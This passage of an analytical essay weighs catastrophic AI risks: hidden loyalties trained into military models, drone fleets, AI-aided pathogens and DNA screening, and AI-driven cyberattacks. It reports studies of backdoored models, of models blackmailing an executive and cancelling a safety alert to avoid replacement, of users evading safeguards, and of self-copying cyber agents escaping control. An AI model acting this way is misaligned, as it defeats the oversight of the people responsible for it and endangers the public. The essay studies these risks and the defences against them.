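| Secret loyalties | Someone at an AI company trains a hidden allegiance into a model, which helps build later models and passes it on until the armed forces use one | Independent audits of models, training data and code, and security that also restrains the company's executives |
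| Exclusive access | A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons | Several independent groups get access, and companies disclose what their AI can do |

The first danger is closest to existing plans, since the Autonomous Warfare Command would put many American drones under one officer. A law could divide that control, for example by requiring a second authority outside the chain of command to approve any armed use of the drones inside the country.

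Michael warned in his memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to the second danger. He feared a hostile company, whereas Davidson and colleagues also fear officials who would use such a backdoor themselves. Their remedy applies to every supplier, which fits the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than other models.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't suggest that any commercial model has a secret loyalty, but it does mean that the Pentagon can't rule one out just by testing how a model normally behaves.

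Some of these safeguards depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A president who wanted a personal army would oppose an audit of it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that companies write limits into their government contracts. Anthropic had done so, and it puts its losses from the Pentagon's response in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters. Other safeguards are more robust because they start working before anyone plans a coup. If three companies supply an army's software, for example, a plotter has to corrupt or win over all three.

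### Weapons that turn on their owners

A plotter with an AI army would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seized power this way would make it easy for the AI to take power for itself, because the plotter could not easily use people to keep it under control. A lawful government that replaced most of its soldiers with drones would face the same risk. If the software coordinating the drones stopped following orders, the government would have few armed people left to stop them.

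An intruder could exploit the same weakness. A fleet of 100,000 drones may run the same program and accept the same update, so one intruder could take over all of them at once, which nobody could do to 100,000 soldiers. In 2009, Iraqi insurgents used $26 software to intercept unencrypted video from American Predator drones. They could only watch the video, and steering the aircraft would have been much harder. Drones that fly without a radio link are harder to break into during flight, but their owners can't recall them, so if an intruder altered the software before launch, the drones might be impossible to stop.

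The death toll would depend on the arsenal. At the Ukrainian rates of four to twenty drones per death, a million FPV drones turned against a population would kill between 50,000 and 250,000 people. That would be one of the worst disasters since the Second World War, though below the threshold for a global catastrophe. A hijacked arsenal of larger weapons could kill many more.

Some experiments show language models acting against their operators. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. When the models learned that an executive planned to replace them, many tried to blackmail him. In one deliberately extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most models were willing to cancel the alert that would have saved him. The war games in which models launched nuclear strikes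 against a supervisor's orders are closer to a military setting.

These results are still far from an armed takeover by AI. The researchers designed the office scenario to leave the models few good options, and the models could act only by writing text. Companies have since replaced those models. The program on a Ukrainian or Russian drone does not make plans, so it fails in ordinary ways, such as hitting a wall instead of a propane tank. A takeover would require a much more capable AI that coordinated many weapons, hid its intentions during testing and kept people from cutting off its power and ammunition.

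The danger will grow if armies put such models in charge of drone fleets. According to court documents, the risks of error are greater when a model acts with little supervision. For the next few years, though, a software fault or a hacker seems a more likely cause of mass death than an AI with its own aims. Either could make thousands of drones attack the wrong people without any advance in AI.

### What rulers would still need people for

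An army without soldiers would still need support workers. Batteries run down, sensors fail, and someone has to make the explosives and load the drones. The US Air Force has needed more than 150 people to keep a single Predator in the air around the clock. Small drones need far less care, but if one technician looked after a hundred of them, a fleet of a million would still need 10,000 technicians.

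The people who maintain a drone fleet could refuse to work, and some might sabotage it. But a technician who charges a battery may not know what the drone is for, and doesn't have to see a victim. An attack with drones already in storage could be over before the technicians learned of it. Human staff are therefore a better check on a long campaign of repression, which uses up drones every week, than on a sudden massacre.

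A ruler also needs people to help govern. Drones can kill a crowd, but they can't yet run a prison, collect taxes or search a block of flats. Other institutions could resist. In the United States, for example, state governors have their own National Guard troops, Congress controls military spending, and the armed services have separate commanders and arsenals. A president would have to defeat or win over many of them, unless the machines were so superior that no other forces could stop them. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI of that kind, which no army has.

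The most serious objection is that past rulers found enough willing killers without robots. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men, ordered it to shoot the Jews of Józefów in occupied Poland. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to do it, and about a dozen accepted at first. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the shooting eventually avoided it. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day. In all, the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Killing 83,000 people at the Ukrainian rates would take between 330,000 and 1.7 million drones.

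In Rwanda in 1994, perpetrators killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days, many with machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. Valentino argues that mass killing usually needs less cooperation, because a small, committed group can carry it out while most of the population stands by.

These cases show that people's willingness to refuse does little to protect a minority that the killers have learned to hate or fear. It works better when soldiers identify with the victims, as in Moscow, where Alpha Group's officers would have had to attack a crowd of fellow Russians. Autonomous weapons would add most to the danger in cases like this, where a ruler wants to kill but can't trust the army to do it. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because a ruler who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

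## AI-designed pathogens

A contagious pathogen needs nothing more from the attacker after the first infections because the people who catch it pass it on, whereas a ruler with an army of drones needs factories and technicians for as long as the killing goes on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI company leader its journalists ask in private names a killer pathogen as the biggest worry, though Axios calls such an attack plausible but not likely. The leaders' agreement deserves some weight because they see AI models before the public does. But few of them have worked with pathogens, so they are better placed to judge what AI can explain than how hard the laboratory work is.

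### How an infection multiplies

Suppose that everyone who catches a disease infects two people within five days, and that the disease kills 1 percent of those infected. One case leads to two more after five days, four more after ten, and so on. After n five-day rounds, a total of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people have been infected. The last column of the table gives how many drones it would take to kill as many people at twenty drones per death, the highest estimate based on Ukraine's experience.

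| Days since the first case | People infected | Deaths | Drones needed for as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,047 | 20 | 400 |
| 100 | 2.1 million | 21,000 | 420,000 |
| 130 | 134 million | 1.3 million | 27 million |

In the next five days, the disease would infect enough people to double the death toll without further action by the attacker. An attacker with drones would need another 27 million of them to do the same.

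Real epidemics slow down because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. In a standard epidemic model, this disease would infect about 80 percent of the population if nobody tried to stop it, which would mean about 65 million deaths worldwide.

Defenders can end an epidemic without preventing every infection, because an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If isolation and vaccines cut that number by slightly more than half, from 2 to 0.9, a thousand current cases would lead to about 9,000 more before the outbreak died out. By contrast, a defence that stops half of an attacker's drones saves half the victims. But a response to the epidemic in this example that began twenty days late would have to deal with sixteen times as many cases.

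A contagious pathogen could kill anywhere from a handful of people to tens of millions, depending on a few numbers that the attacker can't know in advance. Some biological weapons don't spread from person to person, so their death toll depends on how much the attacker makes and releases, as with explosives.

### Where AI helps

An attacker would have to get through several stages, and the evidence that AI helps is much better for some than for others.

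| Stage | What it involves | Public evidence that AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to cause an epidemic | None |
| Knowledge | They learn what the work requires | Strong. Models beat experts on written tests |
| Design | They choose a pathogen or alter one | Partial. AI has written working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria |
| Laboratory work | They produce the pathogen | Weak for beginners, and little research on experts |
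| Release | They infect the first people | No published trial |

AI-designed pathogens are only part of the danger, and probably the more distant part. AI could also explain how to work with an existing pathogen, and someone who copies one can skip most of the design stage.

### Viruses that AI has written

In 2025 researchers used Evo and Evo 2, AI models trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages. These viruses infect bacteria and can't infect people. The researchers started from a small, well-known phage and tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, calls this an important step from designing single biological parts to designing whole living systems.

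Designing a human pathogen is much harder than designing a phage. A phage in a dish only has to infect one kind of bacterium, while a virus that causes a pandemic has to survive the human immune system and pass easily between people. Chan and colleagues write that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They also cite later research that found Evo 2's working phage genomes stay close to known natural ones. This makes the designs less inventive, but a slightly altered version of a dangerous virus could still be dangerous.

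Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. Another team then trained the model further on such viruses, which restored a modest part of the missing ability. Leaving out data makes misuse harder but doesn't stop a skilled team with its own copy of the model.

### Tests against expert virologists

Researchers have mostly tested chatbots, which are a different kind of AI from Evo, on how much they know. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, the top-scoring model in 2025 answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists correctly answered 22.1 percent of those in their own specialties. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI's o3 as better than 94 percent of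 experts at such questions. These figures are compatible because the first two are average scores and the third is the share of experts the model beat.

The experts could know their field well and still score low, because an answer counts as correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Each question lists four to ten statements. With six statements there are 64 possible answers, so a random guess would be right less than 2 percent of the time.

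By late 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers, had reached this level. In November the American company Reflection AI released one called Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve other open-weight models on four tests made by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
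|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology, questions without images | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

The expert figures are rough, since for every test except virology, SecureBio says only that the figure is higher than the typical expert's score. Even so, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3 percent on the pathogen test, far above the expert figure. Anyone with suitable computers can now get knowledge that once took years of training.

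Trials with human volunteers are a better way than written tests to find out how much AI helps a beginner. A written test supplies the right question, but a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which of twenty details matters, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

### Why two trials of beginners disagree

Two such trials appeared in February 2026 and seem to contradict each other. Both tested whether people with little biological experience did better with AI than with the internet alone, and both used models from about mid-2025.

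Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts, who had used the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. In an earlier Anthropic trial, run in 2025, on acquiring biological weapons, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical,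 biological, radiological and nuclear).

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

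These success rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people with AI would have finished instead of five, and chance alone can produce or hide a gap of that size. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models' recommendations for materials were often wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

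The top of this range lies just below the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' range, so the difference between the trials is probably not due to chance. The most likely explanation is that AI helped far more with thinking than with handling cells and equipment. Both results can matter at once. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge and a 5 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and so a 1 percent chance of doing both. If AI raises the first chance to 80 percent and leaves the second unchanged, the attacker's overall chance rises fourfold to 4 percent, which still leaves a 96 percent chance of failure.

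The laboratory trial may not predict real attacks well. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find, and models without their usual safety filters. But a committed attacker might work for years and recruit helpers. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the people behind the trial, acknowledges that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size using newer ones.

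### Help for people who already have skills

Beginners may be the wrong people to test. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, an essay about the laboratory trial, argues that AI help for experts matters more and will come first, because experts need much less help to become dangerous. This is persuasive, since someone who can already grow cells doesn't need an AI model to teach them that skill and may lack only the specialised knowledge that the models are best at providing.

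The evidence on how much AI helps experts comes mainly from studies of written plans. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, too small to rule out chance. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped more in a 33-participant trial that Anthropic reported in 2026. Biologists with doctorates who wrote plans for a biological catastrophe scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 without it. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

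No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. Automation may also reduce the need for people with laboratory training. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Such work is routine for a biologist, but many of the novices failed at it.

Some trained researchers already use AI for worrying experiments. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Anthropic that researchers had used Claude in attempts to make known viruses more dangerous. Some of them tried to get around Claude's safeguards or hide the purpose of their work. They may not have wanted to hurt anyone, since scientists sometimes do such experiments to prepare for epidemics and may find the safeguards a nuisance.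 An AI company can therefore have great difficulty telling a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

With most new models, AI companies publish a "system card" that describes their safety tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model gives "limited" help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological or chemical weapons, but admits some uncertainty. For its more capable Mythos models, Anthropic writes of a "substantial risk of uplift". OpenAI took a similar position earlier. Its system card *ChatGPT agent* says the company treated that model as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence.

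Reflection AI reached the more reassuring conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, gives beginners meaningful help with recreating a dangerous virus. It asked 20 people without scientific training, ten with each model, to spend five hours planning how to do it. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans, and the median score was zero in both groups.

The median is a poor guide because an attack may need only one person who succeeds. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, but one scored 56, apparently out of 100. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show what that person would have scored alone. With so few participants, the high score could reflect an unusually able volunteer or a model that occasionally gives a beginner a lot of help.

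| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | At most a mild benefit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 participants, experts with doctorates | Written plans | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
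| Reflection AI | 20 people without scientific training | Written plans | Median of zero with either model |

### The open letter and the screening of DNA orders

On June 3, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who lead rival AI companies, signed an open letter calling for a new law. Scientists, security officials and executives of companies that make DNA also signed it (Quartz, 2026). A US government commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2026), counted 69 signatories.

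GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints in full a letter asking Congress to make gene-synthesis screening mandatory. Laboratories can order DNA online from companies that build it to a requested sequence. A company that screens its orders checks whether the sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The signatories also want companies to keep records, so that investigators could trace an attack to its source. They write that the evidence about present dangers is "genuinely mixed", and that the case for their proposal doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Axios describes the letter less cautiously, as a warning about bioweapons made with AI.

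This is a sensible place for a barrier, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical DNA. The proposal is also convenient for AI companies, since most of the duties would fall on another industry, but some of that industry's executives signed the letter. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily and compete with firms that save money by not screening.

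On November 5, 2026, the US government introduced a DNA screening policy for federal grantees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also require benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to reject any job that approved screening software hasn't cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

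The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the rules largely miss the people who most need checking. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, and bills in both chambers would do so. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

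AI also makes screening harder. Screening software has traditionally looked for sequences similar to known dangerous ones, but AI can design proteins that do the same job as a natural one with a very different sequence. Government tests of the software could include AI-designed sequences, as NTI recommends. Screening would remain worthwhile even if it missed some of them, because the attackers most likely to rely on a chatbot are also the least likely to produce a novel design that works.

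### Filters, and models that have none

Leading AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for signs of misuse. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic sells its most capable model with these classifiers under the name Fable, and the version without them is named Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the Fable 5 release, explains that when a biology question set off that model's classifiers, a weaker model answered it and the user could see the change. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless questions.

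Outsiders have little evidence of how well such filters stop a determined person. Almost 90 percent of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite the safeguards. Most of those models were from the first half of 2025, and companies have strengthened their filters since.

Filters of this kind protect only models that run on a company's own computers. The user of an open-weight model can switch off any separate filter and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't watch what people do with the model or take it back. Many open-weight models also refuse very little even before retraining. Reflection AI gave its 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. The most cautious model refused 77.1 percent, Beam refused 64.6 percent, a third model refused 61.3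 percent, and the other ten each refused at most 35.9 percent.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so when a company finds that its newest model is dangerous, society has only a short time to prepare before anyone can download something similar. Reflection AI defends its release of Beam by arguing that the model adds nothing material to the danger from comparable open models. That is probably true, but if every developer compares its model only with those already available, each small increase in risk looks harmless and the total can grow without limit.

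Outside researchers can study open models and find their faults, but openness is a problem when a model is potentially dangerous. The same is true of specialised biology tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology, in which 57 of the most advanced were examined. Of those considered potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open.

### Reasons for doubt

The need for practical skill is the best-supported reason to doubt that a pandemic made with AI is close. About 94 percent of the novices in the laboratory trial failed, although they had equipment, materials and eight weeks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one. Some researchers think good instructions can replace more hands-on experience than people assume. The trial can't settle this, because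 the instructions participants received were often wrong.

Aum Shinrikyo's experience also gives some reason for doubt. The cult spent several years trying to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Although it had trained scientists, plenty of money and its own laboratories, its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. But part of the failure came from mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, and an AI model could now fill that role.

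A contagious weapon also threatens the people who use it, because an epidemic can spread to the attacker's own country, family or followers. An attacker who wants territory, money or political concessions has little use for such a weapon. This leaves people who want to kill indiscriminately or don't expect to survive, and few of them have both the skills and the patience for years of careful work.

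David Manheim, who researches biological risks, questions the most extreme claim, that a designed disease could kill everyone. He argues that such a disease isn't obviously possible when people are trying to stop it, and that it's even less clear that an AI of roughly human ability could find one. Isolated communities, differences in immunity and quarantine would all protect some people. Manheim allows that an enemy with tremendous resources might plausibly cause extinction by combining disease with other attacks. But such a group would have to spend years and billions of dollars on the plan without anyone noticing, and no such group is known.

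This argument is convincing about extinction but has little bearing on smaller catastrophes. Covid-19 killed millions of people even though governments around the world tried to stop it. A designed disease would not have to be worse than Covid-19 to pass the threshold of one million deaths.

### Government biological programmes

Governments could also use AI to make pathogens. Such a programme would count on both sides of the comparison, as a government weapon and as an AI-designed pathogen. It would also avoid most of the obstacles that stop a lone attacker, because a state already has laboratories, trained staff and suppliers who don't question its orders.

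AI might add little to such a programme in relative terms, because experts who already know how to handle pathogens gain less from a chatbot than beginners do. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, secret data and automated laboratories. For example, an AI model that halves the number of experiments a state laboratory needs could save it years, whereas a beginner who learns from a model how to avoid a common mistake is still far from having a weapon.

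States are also likely to have the most capable AI first. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes bioweapons as the most worrying new weapons that AI could help create. It says that large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control AI of that kind, and that rogue states and terrorists are less likely to get it unless they steal a model or use an open-weight one.

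However, a government has less reason than a terrorist to use a contagious weapon. It has its own population to protect, and an enemy who identified the source could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vaccinating that population beforehand would be hard to hide. A secret weapon is useless as a threat, and an open programme would violate the treaty banning biological weapons. Yet the Soviet Union built a huge secret programme when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. A government may also want such weapons simply because it suspects that its rivals have them.

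The US State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which both countries deny. There is no public evidence that either uses AI to design pathogens, but this is only weak evidence that they don't, because foreign governments didn't learn the true size of the Soviet programme until scientists defected.

A state programme could kill people by accident. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The pathogen did not spread from person to person, so the outbreak stayed local. A leak of a contagious pathogen that AI had helped to improve could cause a pandemic. Such a leak could also come from defensive research, since scientists sometimes create a dangerous variant to test a vaccine against it. If AI lets laboratories design and test many more variants, there will be more opportunities for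 an accident.

Government laboratories also train people who could act alone. In 2001, someone posted letters containing deadly bacteria to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. He would not have needed AI to help with the laboratory work, and he would not have placed a DNA order that a supplier could screen.

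## Cyberattacks and chemical weapons

A hacker can attack from another continent, while a scientist with a dangerous pathogen still has to release it among people. But a cyberattack can injure or kill people only by stopping or misdirecting a machine they depend on.

### How a cyberattack could kill

Power grids, waterworks, hospitals and chemical plants depend on computers that attackers might break into. Past disasters give a rough idea of how many people could die if these systems failed.

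| What fails | How people die | A past failure without hackers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Heat, cold, and medical equipment that stops | Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | About 3,000 |
| Drinking water | Infection or poisoning | Parasites in Milwaukee's supply, 1993 | Dozens |
| Industrial safety systems | Toxic gas, fire or explosion | Gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, 1984 | Several thousand |

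Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, and some of them had no power for months. At the same death rate, a similar collapse across the whole United States would kill about 300,000. A hacker would struggle to cause such a collapse, because the hurricane also wrecked roads, houses and power lines, which take much longer to rebuild than software does to reinstall. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

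An attack on industrial safety systems could do more lasting damage. In 2017 hackers broke into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down when heat or pressure becomes dangerous. The controllers stopped the plant, apparently because the hackers had made a mistake, and nobody was hurt.

### One confirmed death in London

Hospitals provide the best evidence of deaths from cyberattacks. In June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The group used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*, one patient died unexpectedly during the disruption, and the hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack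 on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first time health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

Manx Radio reported that the attack also delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and more than 1,000 operations. Some of those patients may have died sooner as a result, but doctors can rarely prove this in any individual case.

Statistics can reveal deaths that individual investigations miss. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). An earlier version of the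 study estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021 (SecureWorld, 2024).

That estimate leaves out patients with other insurance, so the true number is probably higher. But ransomware has so far killed people only a few at a time, and the six-year total would have to be 15 to 24 times the estimate to reach a thousand.

### The attacks on American water systems

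In July 2026 hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems, according to a count by the US cybersecurity agency (Abdullahi, 2026, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, a pump at the treatment plant stopped. Residents used water from a storage tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that officials suspected Iran, though Washington had not formally blamed anyone.

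*Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that elsewhere the attacks caused flooding, low pressure and notices to boil water, but that officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe. The hackers probably didn't need AI, since they seem to have looked for equipment exposed to the internet, including devices that still had their default passwords. Water operators told McLaughlin that poisoning a supply remotely might be difficult, though a hacker could perhaps burst a pipe by changing the pressure.

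The damage also stayed local. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that most water systems aren't connected to one another, whereas an attack on electricity transmission could affect several states. But some water systems serve millions of people. In 2024, government auditors assessed 1,062 of the larger systems and found serious weaknesses in 97, which together served 26.6 million people.

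### AI that finds flaws and breaks in

Hackers usually break into computer systems through flaws in software, and AI has become very good at finding them. In August 2025, AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Models have improved a great deal since then.

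By November 2026, criminals or spies had automated whole cyberattacks. Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that works out which flaw a new software update repairs, then breaks into computers that don't have the update yet. Google's analysts believe the hackers' attack was the first that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The analysts didn't name a government, and the apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that hackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI probably explains part of that rise, but the count doesn't show how the hackers found each flaw.

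Hackers linked to governments use similar tools. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another China-linked group used an AI tool called Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. The main targets were government agencies and telecommunications companies, which suggests espionage more than sabotage.

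Hackers also seem interested in physical systems. In August, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written programs to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and machinery. The agencies warned of possible "safety incidents" (Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). On December 5 the FBI said that hackers had been using AI agents against governments and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but it named no victims (Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

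Defenders can use the same tools. A company can find and fix a flaw in its own program before anyone else discovers it, as the DARPA contest showed. The FBI also wants organisations to let software cut off an intruder automatically and have staff review the decision later. DARPA-funded researchers are training AI agents to defend water plants.

Defenders gain most from AI where they can install fixes quickly. A web browser may update itself overnight, but a controller in a water plant may be decades old. Its manufacturer has to certify any fix, and the operator may have to shut down the plant to install it. AI could therefore make ordinary computers safer while the machines whose failure can kill people remain exposed for years.

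### Cyber weapons that copy themselves

Killing patients or blacking out a city does little to help criminals make money, but a government at war may want that kind of damage. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue that governments will build AI agents to attack power, water and fuel supplies, and could lose control of the agents. Such an agent would be as much a government weapon as a drone is, even though it fires nothing.

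They argue first that a small state that can't afford nuclear weapons could try to deter a stronger enemy by threatening its infrastructure. It might even set an AI agent to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders, much like the Soviet "Dead Hand". As with drones, fear of a rival could lead a state to deploy an agent before testing it properly.

Dubber and Lazar then compare a rogue agent with a rogue drone. A drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they liken a rogue one to an industrial accident. An agent could copy itself to computers in many countries. It might also split itself into parts that run on different machines and replace any part that defenders remove. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy, and removing them all might require rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

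Several steps in this argument lack evidence. When the paper appeared in June 2025, no state was publicly known to have deployed such an agent. Dubber and Lazar thought the technology was weakest at the last stage of an attack, when the agent decides for itself what damage to do. The attack that Google described has since made that stage more plausible, but breaking into a website is much easier than running a long campaign against a power grid. Google also found that such tools leave obvious traces, which would make a rogue agent easier to find.

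An AI's survival on hijacked computers is even less certain. Dubber and Lazar admit that a large model split between distant machines would run slowly and unreliably, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. They cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware that caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without using any AI, to show that even simple programs can spread. The damage was overwhelmingly financial, so these attacks do not show that malware can kill on a large scale.

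The largest gap in the argument is the step from disruption to mass death. Dubber and Lazar's detailed example is an agent that wipes a country's electoral records, which would cause a political crisis but wouldn't kill anyone directly. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the lower end of what counts as a catastrophe. They don't estimate how long power or water would have to fail to kill that many people.

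Dubber and Lazar's point about losing control deserves more weight than their point about scale. Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked the software platform Hugging Face in summer 2026, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Dubber and Lazar are probably right that a treaty would be hard to verify, because a state that reveals the flaws it exploits lets everyone repair them. Their most useful proposals are manual controls and paper backups, which would help against any attacker. Braham got its water back within hours because its workers could still run the pump themselves.

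### Forty thousand toxic molecules

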